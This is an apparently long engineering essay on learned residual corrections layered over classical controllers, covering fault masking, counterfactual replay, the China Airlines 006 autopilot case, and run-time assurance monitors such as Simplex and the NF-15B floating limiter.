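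An engineer who looks only at this part of the log can't tell whether the network made a mistake, because two different histories can produce the same entries. In one, the network cut the cooling by 10 points for no good reason. The hall warmed by just under 0.4 degrees, and the integral term gradually cancelled the cut.

In the other case, a long surge in computing load had led the integral term to add 10 points of cooling. When the surge ended, the network immediately cut the cooling by 10 points in response to the drop in load. The hall stayed at its setpoint. Without the correction, it would have become up to 0.4 degrees too cold while the integral term slowly wound down.

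Both histories end with +10, −10 and no error, but the correction was a mistake in the first and useful in the second. Readers of the log can tell them apart only if it goes back far enough and includes the computing load.

On robots, too, base controllers can work against useful corrections. Ranjbar, Vien and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Feedback Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Uncertainty*, simulated an arm that inserts a peg 25 millimetres wide into a hole 0.8 millimetres wider. The base is a classical impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring were pulling it towards a target. In one test, the hole position given to the controller was typically off by more than a centimetre. The network, which had a camera, added torques to move the peg over the real hole, and the base controller resisted them as it would an outside push.

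To measure this resistance, the team let the base controller run alone for up to 100 milliseconds at the end of the approach. The more time it had to push against the correction, the less often the robot succeeded. In a stricter version of the test, the base controller's sequence of steps stopped with an error if the arm was not at its planned target. A correction that moved the peg to the right place could therefore trigger an error in the readable part of the system.

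Ranjbar and colleagues avoided the conflict by letting the network alter the position measurement that the base controller receives, so that the controller itself moves the arm in the desired direction. This worked better than adding torques when the hole's position was uncertain, but adding torques worked better when its angle was uncertain, because freeing a stuck peg takes sudden movements. A network that did both performed best overall, and on a real arm it succeeded in 23 of 25 trials with an uncertain angle. But altering the measurement makes the log harder to read, because the base controller responds correctly to a false position. An engineer would need a record of both the true position and the altered one.

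Searching a longer log for correlations may not help either. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integrating controller that held a variable steady against a slowly changing disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller did not measure, but only 0.002 with the variable it controlled. The correlation between the disturbance and the controlled variable was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero.

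An integrating base controller cancels a slow learned correction as it would any other disturbance. An analyst could therefore search a year of data for a link between the correction and the temperature and find none. More data would not help, because the controller would cancel the effect there too. The analyst would do better to look at the base command, which shifts by about the same amount in the opposite direction. An engineer can also test this by adding 5 points to the correction. If the base command settles 5 points lower, the correction clearly reaches the hall, even though the temperature returns to its starting value.

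### Three measures of responsibility

A short incident in the cooling loop shows how much the choice of measure matters. The base controller is proportional again, and an alarm sounds when the hall is 0.5 degrees above its setpoint. Because of a faulty outdoor sensor, the network has held its correction at −4 points all morning, which keeps the hall 0.16 degrees above its setpoint. Then the computing load surges, with d = 2. The temperature climbs towards 0.56 degrees above the setpoint, and the alarm sounds just under four minutes after the surge. At that moment, the base command is +10 points and the correction is still −4.

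| Measure | Calculation | The correction's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the command | 4 of 14 points, ignoring signs | 29% |
| Share of the command's variance | The correction never changed | 0% |
| Replay without the correction | The temperature peaks at 0.40 degrees | Without it, no alarm |

Each part's share of the command measures the relative size of its contribution when the alarm sounded. It does not show whether 4 points mattered. Because it ignores signs, it also does not show that the correction was reducing the cooling in a hall that was already too warm.

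The share of variance does worse, because it misses any error that stays constant. It can also overstate the network's role. A correction that switches between +10 and −10 points every ten seconds would account for nearly all the variance but move the temperature by less than 0.02 degrees, since the hall takes minutes to respond. If the base controller integrates, this measure would assign about half the variance to a slowly varying correction and half to the opposite change in the base command, although the network caused both.

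Counterfactual replay re-runs an event from the same starting state with one part of the controller removed. It is the only one of the three that concerns the outcome itself, but its result depends on how engineers define that outcome. If the alarm had been set at 0.35 degrees, it would have sounded with or without the correction, even though the correction would have added the same 0.16 degrees.

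Replay does not divide responsibility between joint causes either. Without the surge, the temperature would have stayed at 0.16 degrees, so both the surge and the correction were necessary for the alarm. The Shapley value, from game theory, can divide responsibility between them by adding the causes in every order and averaging what each contributes. Here, whichever cause is added second sets off the alarm, so each receives half the responsibility.

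*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to divide an effect among several decision makers. It also shows how an action produces its effect. In one simulation, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at a particular step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and about 54% from changes in the patient's condition.

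The effect of the steady −10-point correction can be split in the same way. The correction directly warms the hall by 2 degrees, and the base controller's response removes 1.6 of them, leaving 0.4. As shares of that total, the two effects are 500% and −400%. When one part of a controller is cancelling the other's effect, an engineer will probably find degrees easier to use than percentages.

### What a replay needs

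*OPERA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that run optical experiments, audits a recorded decision by copying the simulator's state at that point, then running the chosen action and five alternatives over the same period. The comparison is fair because each run starts from an exact copy of the state. For a real machine, however, engineers have to reconstruct the state, the disturbances and the machine's behaviour from records.

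The state includes the controller's memory, so the result of a replay depends on when it starts. Suppose the hall's base controller has a slow integral term that added 4 points to cancel the faulty correction before the surge arrived. In the actual event, the temperature peaks at nearly 0.4 degrees. If the engineer starts the replay at the surge and removes only the correction, the 4 extra points remain in the integral term and the peak is about 0.24 degrees. If the engineer starts the same replay before the sensor failed, the integral term has nothing to cancel and the peak is again nearly 0.4 degrees.

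According to the first replay, the correction added 0.16 degrees, while the second shows that it made no difference. Both results are right because the replays test different scenarios. In the first, someone switches off the network at the surge, and in the second, the network never acts.

The disturbances are often missing from the log, but an engineer with a model of the hall can sometimes recover them. Rearranging the equation of the cooling loop gives

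d = T dx/dt + x + k u

In the incident with the proportional controller, the temperature levels off at 0.56 degrees and the total command at 7.2 points, so d = 0.56 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 2, which is the size of the surge. The replay is also not very sensitive to errors in the model. If the engineer thinks k is 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2, the estimate of d changes, but the replayed peak stays between 0.39 and 0.43 degrees and there is still no alarm.

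This method assumes that the disturbance would have been the same without the correction. But if the correction makes the hall warmer, and server fans speed up and give off more heat, part of what looks like an outside disturbance is a result of the correction. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn more generally that different causal models can fit the same records but differ on what would have happened otherwise. Choosing between such models requires assumptions beyond the records. Triantafyllou and colleagues' method assumes, among other things, that the unobserved sources of randomness are independent.

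Pen spinning tolerates much less error than a server hall does. A replay cannot just play back the recorded commands, because the remaining controller has to respond to the new situation. When people pushed or dragged the pen in tests by Liu, Cui and colleagues, the feedback controllers completed every trial, but playing back commands recorded from successful runs completed only 0% to 16%.

A replay of such a task would also need a very good simulator. The team trained policies in a simulator calibrated to the real hand, and those policies failed in all 50 real trials on each of the ten tasks. In early experiments, two other simulators that relied partly or entirely on neural networks predicted unseen command sequences reasonably well. They became less accurate when a controller responded to the simulated states or when training changed the controller's behaviour. A simulator that reproduces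 the log may therefore still fail in a replay, because removing the correction changes how the system behaves.

Replaying an event in simulation can also mislead engineers about what a learned correction does. While refining the base policy in simulation, the team left out its first correction, which had learned to cope with real contact forces and would not necessarily help there. Similarly, a correction that compensates for errors in the base controller's model can look useless or even harmful if engineers replay the event with that same model, because the errors disappear. The voltage optimiser that worked with line resistances 1.5 times too high would look nearly perfect in a simulator that used the same wrong values.

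### Why the network gave that value

Replay can show that a correction of −4 points set off the alarm, but not why the network produced that correction. If the log contains the network's inputs, an engineer can easily investigate part of the reason without a simulator, by changing one input and running the network again. Suppose the outdoor sensor read 10 degrees on a 30-degree day, and entering the true value changes the correction from −4 to +1. The sensor fault then explains most of the error.

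If all the inputs were correct, the same test shows only which of them influenced the output, not whether the network should have responded to them in that way. Engineers can judge that only if the correction has a meaning they can check, as in Jihong Kim and colleagues' robot arm, where the correction estimates a missing torque.

Some papers describe residual learning as easier to explain. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns engine control units, calls the training process "more explainable" because the network explores only near a proven controller. That controller can be a look-up table, a set of rules or a PID controller. Staying close to it helps an engineer predict the approximate command, but doesn't explain why the correction was +3 at one moment and −3 at the next.

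Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*. Their wheeled robot carries a piece of bread to a table and puts it on a plate. The base policy was trained on human demonstrations, and learned corrections can change each of its commands by up to 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. The corrections raised successes from 10 to 19 out of 20 attempts.

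Gong and colleagues plotted the corrections to the robot's forward speed and arm height. The corrections occurred mainly when the robot accelerated and when the arm lowered the bread. The researchers interpret them as compensating for the robot's inertia and for inaccuracies in the arm, and conclude that the learned behaviour is physically interpretable.

Their list of failures gives this interpretation some support. Of the base policy's ten failures, six happened because the robot stood in the wrong place and four because it released the bread at the wrong height. The plotted corrections therefore affect the movements that the base policy tended to get wrong.

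An operator could use these plots to predict roughly when the correction will be active, and the limit gives its maximum size. Its direction on a new attempt would be harder to predict. The timing alone is weak evidence that a correction is right, because a badly trained network might also be most active while the arm is lowering the bread. The plots cover only two of the ten commands, on one of three tasks.

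In the same design, one network corrects the wheels, and another corrects the arm using the wheel correction as an input. A mistake in the wheel correction can therefore cause one in the arm correction. The two networks' mistakes are also hard to separate during training, because both networks learn from a single reward for completing the task. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that arm failures may distort the scores from which the wheel network learns.

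The first correction in the pen-spinning work is easier to explain because people helped design it. They looked through recordings for the moment when the pen fell or jammed and, where needed, marked where it should have been. Software and human edits then narrowed the search to a few finger joints, usually no more than four, and to the direction in which each should move. Trials on the real hand determined the timing and strength. A network then learned to reproduce the corrections. Its corrections are large near the chosen failures and almost zero at many other steps, similar to those plotted for the wheeled robot, but here the engineers know which failure each correction was meant to prevent.

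Even with this method, finding the cause took judgement. In most of the tasks, the visible failure came soon after the mistake. But when the hand throws the pen around its thumb, a bad launch may not be visible until the pen has left the fingers, so a person had to decide which earlier grip was responsible.

No published user study appears to test how well operators understand learned corrections added to a trusted controller. In Gong and colleagues' work, a single trained operator supervised all the training and took over when a failure seemed close. The share of steps with human intervention fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. This suggests that the robot needed less help, but it doesn't show that the operator understood the corrections any better. A direct test would be to show operators the measurements and the base command from a new run, ask them to predict the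 correction's direction, and check whether seeing earlier logs improves their predictions.

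## Finding faults that the correction compensates for

Attribution and replay begin after somebody has noticed a failure. Maintenance engineers would rather find a clogged filter or a drifting sensor while the machine still works, but a learned correction can make this harder by compensating for the fault's symptoms, which is called masking. In Johannink and colleagues' simulation, for example, a learned correction masked a constant bias.

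### Comparing a machine with its model

The simplest fault alarm sounds when one measurement crosses a limit. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, notes that such alarms are reliable but react only after a fairly large change, and usually don't show what has failed. A model of the machine allows a finer test. Software can give the model the same commands as the machine and subtract the model's output from the measured one (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026, *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*). The difference, called the mismatch signal here, should stay near zero through ordinary disturbances and move when something breaks. Fault-detection engineers call it a residual, but it is unrelated to the learned correction.

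For the cooling loop, a suitable mismatch signal is

m = T dx/dt + x + k u − d̂

where d̂ is the disturbance that engineers expect from the measured computing load and outdoor temperature. In a healthy hall, m is about zero. Now suppose a fault costs 8 points of cooling, so that a command of 93% cools only as well as 85% used to. The signal rises to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 degrees and stays there, whichever controller supplies the extra cooling.

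Detecting a fault is easier than isolating it, or finding which part has failed. Suppose the hall's thermometer starts to read half a degree too warm. A base controller with an integral term cools the hall until the reading returns to the setpoint, which takes 2.5 extra points of cooling. The log then shows a temperature at the setpoint, a command 2.5 points above normal and m = 0.5 degrees. A fault that reduces cooling by 2.5 points produces the same log.

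Diagnosability makes this distinction precise. Sampath and colleagues defined it in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995) for systems that change through separate events, only some of which sensors record. A type of fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of events after it occurs, every history that fits the record contains a fault of that type. On a machine that runs continuously, elapsed time can replace the event count. The thermometer fault is not diagnosable while the hall runs steadily, because the history with a cooling fault fits the record just as well however long the engineers wait, but a second thermometer would let them tell the two faults apart.

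### How feedback moves the evidence

A good feedback loop hides faults even without a learned part. The base controller counteracts a loss of cooling just as it would counteract a mistaken correction, so the 8-point fault warms the hall by only 0.32 degrees, or not at all once an integral term has acted. The fault then shows up in the command, which is 8 points higher, rather than in the temperature.

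*Fault diagnosis based on controller modification* calls this a major problem for finding faults in the machine's parameters. The usual remedy is to add a test signal to the command and watch the response, but feedback suppresses that response too, so the test signal has to be larger and disturbs the machine more. McNabb and Qin show in *Fault Diagnosis in the Feedback-Invariant Subspace of Closed-Loop Systems* that feedback also obscures where a fault comes from, as it does with the thermometer. Some diagnosis methods stop working under ordinary proportional-integral control, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues in *A class of observer-based fault diagnosis schemes under closed-loop control*.

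The command also affects how sensitive a detector can be. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) derives a fault-detection condition in which the command appears on both sides, so a larger command can raise the detection threshold but can also change the fault's visible effect. In the cooling loop, suppose engineers know the sensitivity k only to within 10%. When the command is 13 points above normal, the model's prediction could be wrong by 0.02 × 13 = 0.26 degrees, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high. Any fault equivalent to less than 1.3 points of command could then escape detection.

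Other faults stay hidden because normal operation never reaches the conditions that expose them. Matei, Zhenirovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Joint feedback control and fault diagnosis disambiguation*, simulated a quadcopter whose base controller resembles PID without the integral term. Each test cut one rotor's maximum squared speed by 60%. The diagnosis software was given perfect measurements and the information that exactly one rotor was faulty, but it assigned each of the four a 25% probability of being the faulty one, whichever had failed. The rotors never had to spin fast enough during the flight to reveal the lower limit.

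Matei and colleagues propose testing for the four possible faults by making small changes to the quadcopter's commands. The changes are chosen so that the faults produce measurements as different as possible while the quadcopter still reaches its destination. A correction that has learned to cancel disturbances may also cancel these changes, so engineers would have to freeze it during the test or include its response in their model.

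### An alarm on the base command

Many control systems already have alarms on the controller's output, since a command that stays high suggests that the equipment is underperforming. Suppose the cooling loop has an alarm that sounds when the base controller's output exceeds 90%. Without a network, the 8-point fault raises the output from 85% to 93%, which triggers the alarm.

With the network installed, the correction may supply those 8 points, leaving the base controller at 85%. A further fault then costs 5 more points. The correction can add only 2 before it reaches its 10-point limit, so the base controller supplies the other 3:

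| Condition | Base output | Correction | Total command | Alarm at 90% base output | Cooling left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 85% | 0 | 85% | Silent | 15 points |
| Fault costing 8 points | 85% | +8 | 93% | Silent | 7 points |
| Further fault costing 5 points | 88% | +10 | 98% | Silent | 2 points |

The hall is still at its setpoint, but it has lost most of its reserve. A surge in computing load with d = 2 needs 10 more points of cooling. A healthy hall has 15 in reserve, but this one has only 2. The temperature rises toward 1.6 degrees above the setpoint and passes half a degree above it in under four minutes. The alarm sounds only when the base output reaches 90%. With the correction at +10, the total is then 100%, so the alarm, which used to sound with 10 points of cooling left, now sounds with none.

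The work may not be divided this way. A base controller with an integral term ends up supplying whatever cooling the correction does not. If the network responds only to temperature errors and returns to zero at the setpoint, the base controller eventually supplies all 8 points and its alarm sounds as before. The base output stays low if the network responds to another sign of the fault, such as warmer air leaving the cooling unit, or if someone has retrained it on data from the faulty hall.

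An alarm on the total command would have caught the original fault, when the total was 93%. But it would also sound during a healthy load surge, which brings the total to 95%, so the mismatch signal is a better way to detect faults. The software that computes this signal must also use the total command. If it still receives only the base output after engineers add the network, it computes 1.6 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 and reports that the hall is healthy.

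An engineer cannot tell the 8-point fault from no fault using a log of only the temperature, the load and the base output, however long the log runs. Recording the correction as well removes the ambiguity. The network causes this problem only because the old instruments record just part of the command, the base output, and not the correction added to it.

Good monitoring doesn't restore lost capacity, though. *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) simulated grid inverters that lost capacity at 100 seconds and again at 150 seconds. One of the controllers it tested had no learned correction, but detected such losses and switched between settings that engineers had prepared. It kept the voltage acceptable after the first loss, but the voltage settled lower after the second. When the load changed at 200 seconds, the inverters had too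 little capacity left and the voltage fell below 0.9 per unit.

### How much adaptation can hide

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured how often software finds a fault when the controller adapts to it. The software keeps a set of all models that fit the recorded commands and measurements, given a known limit on random disturbances. It reports a fault when the healthy model is no longer in the set, or when no model fits.

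The simulated system had two state variables. A mild fault changed one coefficient from 1 to 0.99 for ten steps, and a severe fault followed. The team ran three model predictive controllers 120 times each:

| Controller | Mild fault detected | Average steps to detect it | Severe fault detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its original model | 84.2% | 5.9 | 100% |
| Adapts its model | 44.2% | 6.3 | 96.7% |
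| Adapts its model and probes for faults | 99.2% | 3.9 | 100% |

The averages cover only the runs in which the software found the fault. The adaptive controller updated its model to match the changed system, so it followed its target better than the controller with the outdated model and varied its commands less. The smaller variations gave the software less information for finding the fault.

The third controller minimizes a function that includes the size of the set of possible models, so it chooses more informative commands while that set is large and returns to normal control as the set shrinks. Safety limits apply throughout. Daniels and colleagues found that this controller eventually followed the target better than the other two because it identified the changed system sooner.

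None of these controllers contained a neural network, and the adaptive one changed its model instead of adding a correction. The mechanism probably also applies to learned corrections, because they can make a faulty machine run more smoothly too. The loss was large only for the mild fault, but maintenance engineers most want to catch faults while they are mild.

### The correction as a fault indicator

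Defenders of residual learning can reply that the correction helps reveal faults. As Jihong Kim and colleagues remark, good compensation removes a disturbance's traces from the machine's motion. The correction still contains those traces, so an engineer who sees it settle at +8 points after months near zero has a reason to inspect the cooling. With the base controller alone, those 8 points would be mixed into an integral term that also responds to load and weather. If the correction covers only what the base controller cannot account for, it may show the fault more clearly than the original system did.

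The engineer also needs the base output, because the base controller may only be cancelling a mistaken correction. The hall needs more cooling than usual if the total command is 93%, but not if it is 85%.

*Adaptive PD-like Fault Tolerant Controller for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds an indicator of this kind to a classical controller. A mismatch signal controls a gate that raises the classical controller's gains only when a fault degrades performance. On a precision positioning system with sudden changes in friction, the controller kept the error within its permitted range, so an alarm on the error would not have gone off. A log of the gate, however, would show when the controller started to compensate. The gate is easier to interpret because the added part is an adaptive formula rather than a neural network.

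The closest evidence for a learned correction comes from *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*. Its base controller is also learned, so its experiments can test whether the correction's size indicates a fault, but not the value of a readable base. The correction learns while a simulated robot runs, from the difference between the joints' movements and those recorded from the healthy robot. In one test, the team added a constant bias to the motor commands partway through a run and later removed it. The correction stayed near zero before the fault, grew during it and shrank quickly afterwards. On a simulated two-legged runner without faults, adding the correction changed the average total reward per run by less than 0.5%.

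The paper also gives a way to measure the correction's activity over a run of N steps:

E = (1/N) Σ |rₜ|²

where rₜ is the correction at step t. A brief disturbance raises E for a while, but if E stays high, the robot or its surroundings have probably changed. Performance alone would understate the change. With weakened motors, the correction raised the runner's return from 3,612 to 7,239, so an operator who watched only the return would have thought the fault much milder than it was.

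A low E is weaker evidence that the machine is healthy. The gate that holds back the correction in normal operation opens only after a sustained fall in reward, so a fault that has not yet reduced the reward does not affect E. Another rule suppresses corrections that oppose the base command overall, which could hide a fault that calls for less force. Because the team measured recovery instead of detection, the results don't show how many faults the indicator would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

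### When the indicator fails

Different faults can require the same correction. Suppose the hall needs 8 extra points of cooling because a damper is stuck, which removes 8 points at any setting, or because a coil is dirty, which removes 8.6% of whatever the cooling delivers. At a total command of 93%, the two faults have the same effect. Lowering the command to 83% would distinguish them in principle, because the dirty coil would then remove only 7.1 points. But after one minute, the hall's temperature would differ by less than 0.02 degrees between the two faults, while the test itself would have warmed the hall by about 0.2 degrees. The engineer would need a longer test, a very precise thermometer or a look at the damper.

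Using more signals makes it easier to tell faults apart. Isermann describes a motor that controls cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft, running in closed loop. An increase in the motor's electrical resistance and an offset in its voltage measurement produced patterns that differed in only one symptom, but by combining eight symptoms, the diagnosis software could still distinguish ten faults. A correction with many components might provide similar patterns, but E reduces the components to one number. In the cerebellar-inspired work, the team tried to reproduce the learned corrections with a fixed formula, but the corrections differed so much that they had to fit a separate one for each type and severity of fault. The pattern of a correction may therefore reveal more about the fault than its size does.

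Retraining can lower the indicator while the fault remains. The same team's procedure for long-lasting faults, called consolidation, records the correction once it has settled and fits a fixed adapter that produces nearly the same output. The learning part then has less to correct and can deal with the next fault. The paper counts consolidation as successful when E falls far below its earlier level, even though the robot's motors are still as weak as before.

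Slow wear is especially easy to miss in this way. If dirt in the cooling system reduces the hall's capacity by one point a month, and engineers retrain the network every month and compare its correction with the previous month's, they never see a change of more than one point, even though the hall has lost 8 points after eight months. They can avoid this by comparing each month's correction with the one from the first weeks after installation. If retraining moves part of the correction into an adapter or the base controller's settings, they also need to add that part back before comparing.

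The indicator also can't exceed the clipping limit. The correction is +10 points whether the faults require 10 points of compensation or 14, and only the base output shows the rest. The simulated robots' corrections had limits too, and with some of the most severe faults on the humanoid robot, performance was worse with the correction than without it. In such cases a large correction is still a sign of a fault, but it may also be making performance worse.

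### What the crew of China Airlines 006 could see

Even a reliable indicator helps only if someone watches it. NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes in detail a crew who missed one. Their autopilot was conventional and had no learned component.

In February 1985, flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards San Francisco on its way to Los Angeles when the outer engine on the right wing lost thrust. The engines on the left now pushed the aircraft into a turn to the right. Pilots would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It held the aircraft level by turning the control wheel to the left, and as the aircraft slowed, it had to turn the wheel further. The flight recorder captured both the wheel and the bank angle:

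| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

For over a minute, the wheel moved steadily towards the autopilot's limit while the bank hardly changed. After the wheel reached the limit, the aircraft went from nearly level to a 64-degree bank in 67 seconds. The cooling loop's temperature would similarly stay steady until the reserve ran out.

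The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. The heading had changed by only about 4 degrees by 10:14, too little to notice easily. According to the NTSB, the airspeed and the wheel were the only signs in the cockpit that control was getting worse. But the captain's hands were off the wheel, and it was not among the instruments he regularly checked. The investigators concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

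The crew knew about the engine fault, but the autopilot had hidden how much of its authority the fault was using up. The procedure in the training manual for dealing with this was to trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot. The wheel served as a gauge of how much the autopilot was compensating. An operator of the cooling loop would need a similar gauge, such as a display of the total command and of how much of the correction's 10 points is in use.

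One accident cannot show how often compensation misleads people. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two of the aircraft's earlier flights, and the crews had restarted it without incident. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and it listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

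The captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster and regain speed. Within about four seconds the wheel returned to the centre, which removed the force resisting the roll. The investigators note that a person who takes over from automation needs time to work out what the aircraft is doing, and that a deviation can grow in the meantime. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

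## Switching the correction off and returning to the base controller

Switching off a learned correction can be as abrupt as disconnecting the autopilot was on flight 006, and the base controller then has to take over from whatever state the machine is in. The fourth premise in the case for readability is that the base controller can do this. If so, operators can tolerate a network they do not understand, because they can always return to a controller they understand.

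The premise holds easily in the cooling loop. Suppose a surge in computing load (d = 2) has lasted an hour, and the network has kept the hall at its setpoint with a correction of +10 points. An operator then switches the network off. The temperature rises towards 0.4 degrees above the setpoint, the level it would have reached under the base controller alone, and gets most of the way there in four minutes. The total command drops from 95% to 85%, then climbs to 93% as the base controller responds. An alarm set at half a degree does not go off, and nobody has to intervene.

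The hall's stability and spare cooling capacity also help make the handover safe. The proportional controller helps because it has no memory that could hold a wrong value, and its gain still suits the hall. Many machines lack at least one of these advantages, so engineers need a way to tell when a handover is still safe.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

The best-known design for returning to a base controller is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one, so that the whole system gains the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second.

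*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the wider family of such designs. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state and the controller's commands, and a switching rule determines when a simpler, verified backup controller takes over. The untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

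The switching rule has to act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a wall. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the wall is already certain to crash, even though it has not hit anything yet.

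The backup controller therefore has to take over at 40 metres or earlier. If the monitor checks only every half second, the untrusted controller might accelerate between checks. At 2 metres per second squared, the car would cover about 10 metres before the next check and reach 21 metres a second, from which it needs 44 metres to stop. The safe switching distance is then about 54 metres.

Engineers can calculate the safe states of some machines in advance. For others, software repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre during operation and checks that it ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. Designers also choose when to return control to the untrusted controller. A latched system stays with the backup controller until it meets a stated release condition, whereas an unlatched one switches back as soon as the state is safe. If the network is faulty, an unlatched system could switch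 back and forth indefinitely.

With this approach, the safety guarantee does not depend on the untrusted controller, so engineers can make that controller as complex as they like, or replace it, without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues stress that the proof is about a model of the machine, and that it becomes invalid if the real machine differs significantly from that model.

In residual learning, the base controller is always active, so switching off the network means setting the correction to zero. Clipping the correction makes monitoring easier because it limits how far the network can push the machine between two checks. The monitor still has to check whether the base controller could recover on its own from the current state. Good performance does not show that it could, since the network may be performing well in a state the base controller cannot handle. For instance,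 the humanoid robot of Jeon and colleagues could use two gaits only with its learned correction, and a strict Simplex rule would have forbidden both. Designers therefore have to choose between a correction that extends what the machine can do and a base controller that can always take over.

The rule may also make the monitor switch earlier than necessary, because the states from which the base controller is certain to recover are hard to calculate and engineers use a cautious estimate. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for a wheeled robot that follows a path. They divide the possible operating conditions into small ranges and certify a safe region for each range in advance. While the robot drives, software assembles the region that fits the current conditions.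 It can also choose between several verified backup controllers. In tests, including some on a real robot, the system stayed safe when the team injected faults and when a network trained to imitate another controller was driving. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

All of this assumes that somebody has verified the backup controller. Many PID loops in factories and buildings have only a record of working well. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance and relies on checks during operation. That would suit an old, unverified loop, but its good record would then no longer count as evidence of safety by itself.

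Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out an architecture in which run-time assurance can replace design-time assurance when a function is too complex for the usual methods. The 2017 version covered only unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and their co-authors, who work at the US aviation regulator, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning for the revision. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the earlier version to learned components. It allows for components that "may still contain surprises" as long as the architecture keeps those surprises from affecting safety. Process plants and buildings seem to have no equivalent standard for learned controllers.

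### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006 NASA test pilots flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network that learned during the flight and was meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The network added its output to a classical controller's command, and the crew could switch the network off, so the flights are a rare test of the fourth premise on a real machine with people on board.

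The classical part used dynamic inversion, which runs a simplified model of the aircraft backwards to find the control-surface positions that should produce a desired movement. A PID controller then corrected the remaining error. The network had only 23 adjustable weights in total across pitch, roll and yaw, according to *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007). Each weight multiplied one named signal, such as the pitch error or the angle of attack. Changing some of them had the same effect as changing the PID gains.

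The weights changed whenever the aircraft failed to respond as intended. To keep the network from reacting to trivial errors, the engineers added dead zones so that it ignored any error below 120% of those seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft. They also limited the size of each weight.

Running the network on a single processor with no backup kept the hardware and software simple, but it meant the engineers had to assume that the network might send an extreme command at any moment and hold it. They put the protections against this in the flight control computer, which had four redundant channels. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes how those protections developed.

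An early monitor switched back to the aircraft's conventional control laws whenever a measurement such as acceleration left its permitted range. In simulation, the team made the network command a sudden, sustained pitch-up. The monitor tripped at 6 g and switched controllers as designed, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. The switch came too late because the monitor checked the aircraft's response rather than the network's command. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

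The engineers then added what they called a floating limiter, which surrounds the network's command with a window that slowly follows it. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. When the command reaches the edge, it can move only as fast as the window does, and the network stops learning. If the command stays at the edge for more than a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the network disengages. The limiter thus allows small corrections to be quick but makes large ones slow. In the pitch-up test, it held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

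Before flight, the team tested the switch-off in simulation. They simulated each planned manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting an extreme network command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If the simulated load exceeded 80% of the design limit, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared it.

### Flying with reduced stability

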